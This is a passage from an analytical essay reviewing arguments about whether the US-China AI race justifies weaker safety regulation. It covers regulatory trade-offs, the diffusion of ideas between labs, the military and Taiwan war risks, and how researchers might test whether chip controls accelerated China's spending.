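*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines what the belief in a race does to regulation. It attacks what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than safety rules could. Abiri accepts national security as the test and argues that the idea depends on three assumptions:

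1. Going faster produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down a lot.
3. The lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up for it.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He disputes the second with the argument, discussed earlier, that good rules can help innovation. On the third, he argues that unregulated AI would help enemies with cyberattacks and disinformation, later with biological weapons, and would eventually leave people unable to control AI at all. If both countries drop their rules to outrun each other, both face more danger and neither gains a lasting lead.

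Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race to win. The space race could be won by reaching the Moon, but countries can keep improving AI indefinitely. One country could win for good only by conquering the other or permanently disabling its research. Ideas also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the methods secret, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Once competitors saw that the approach worked, they knew where to look.

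But a short lead is also an argument against slowing down. If Chinese developers can catch up in a few months, the United States gains little by racing but could lose its lead by pausing for that long. Rapid diffusion supports a slowdown only if followers also slow down when there is less to copy, or if losing the lead does little harm. Arbel and Tokson argue that losing it would do little harm, because a lead in AI is worth having but is no different in kind from a lead in other industries.

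Many people would reply that the military stakes are real whatever anyone calls the competition. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so disable that rival's nuclear deterrent. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. But even unjustified fears might make leaders quicker to strike in a crisis.

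The disagreement is largely about AI that builds its own successors without human help. For Rhodium Group, the fundamental question is whether such AI would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect only gradually. If the advantage were decisive, the race would have something like a finish line after all. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would be, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. But even a decisive lead would not help a country that lost control of its own AI, which is why Rendall and colleagues want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and together with China.

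Dropping the word "race" wouldn't remove the commercial pressure either. American companies compete fiercely with each other, and in Gan's model three companies race with no foreign rival. Talk of a race probably has more effect on what governments are willing to regulate, but it doesn't always persuade them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and didn't pass it, even though supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China.

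### The risk of war

The worst result of a fiercer rivalry would be a war. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI thanks to Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. China or the United States might also attack the other's data centres.

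Chip controls could add to this danger, because China has less to lose from a halt in Taiwanese production if it can't buy the best chips made there. A domestic pause should reduce the danger, since Beijing would have less reason to fear an imminent American breakthrough.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Raising the chance of war by even one percentage point would cancel a good part of the benefit of a modest restriction, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the increase.

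### How to tell a worsened race from a faster one

Even without restrictions, China and the United States would both be spending more on AI in 2026 than before, because AI has become much more useful and profitable. To show that restrictions made the race worse, researchers would have to separate the effect of the restrictions from the effect of this boom.

Timing can help show whether American controls prompted sudden actions such as mineral bans, but it is less help with spending programmes that take years. For those programmes, researchers could compare China with countries that had similar ambitions in AI but faced no American controls. If China's state spending on AI and chips had grown at a similar rate to theirs until October 2022 and much faster afterwards, that would suggest the controls had accelerated it. However, no country is a close match for China, and its disputes with the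 United States over tariffs and Taiwan would also affect the result.

Internal records would be better evidence of leaders' motives. Minutes of a meeting in Beijing, for example, could show that leaders approved a programme because of a particular American rule, so researchers would not have to infer this from dates. Historians usually wait decades for such documents. For now, researchers have to rely on public statements, which are less reliable because officials have an incentive to blame the other side for their own build-up.

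A domestic slowdown would be the most useful test of whether self-restraint reassures a rival. If it does, Chinese officials should become less suspicious of safety talks after American companies slow down, and state support for catching up should grow more slowly than before. If the race would have sped up anyway, neither should change. The American slowdowns of 2026 can't show which is true because China faced new restrictions at the same time. Anthropic announced its six-week delay two weeks after the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules.
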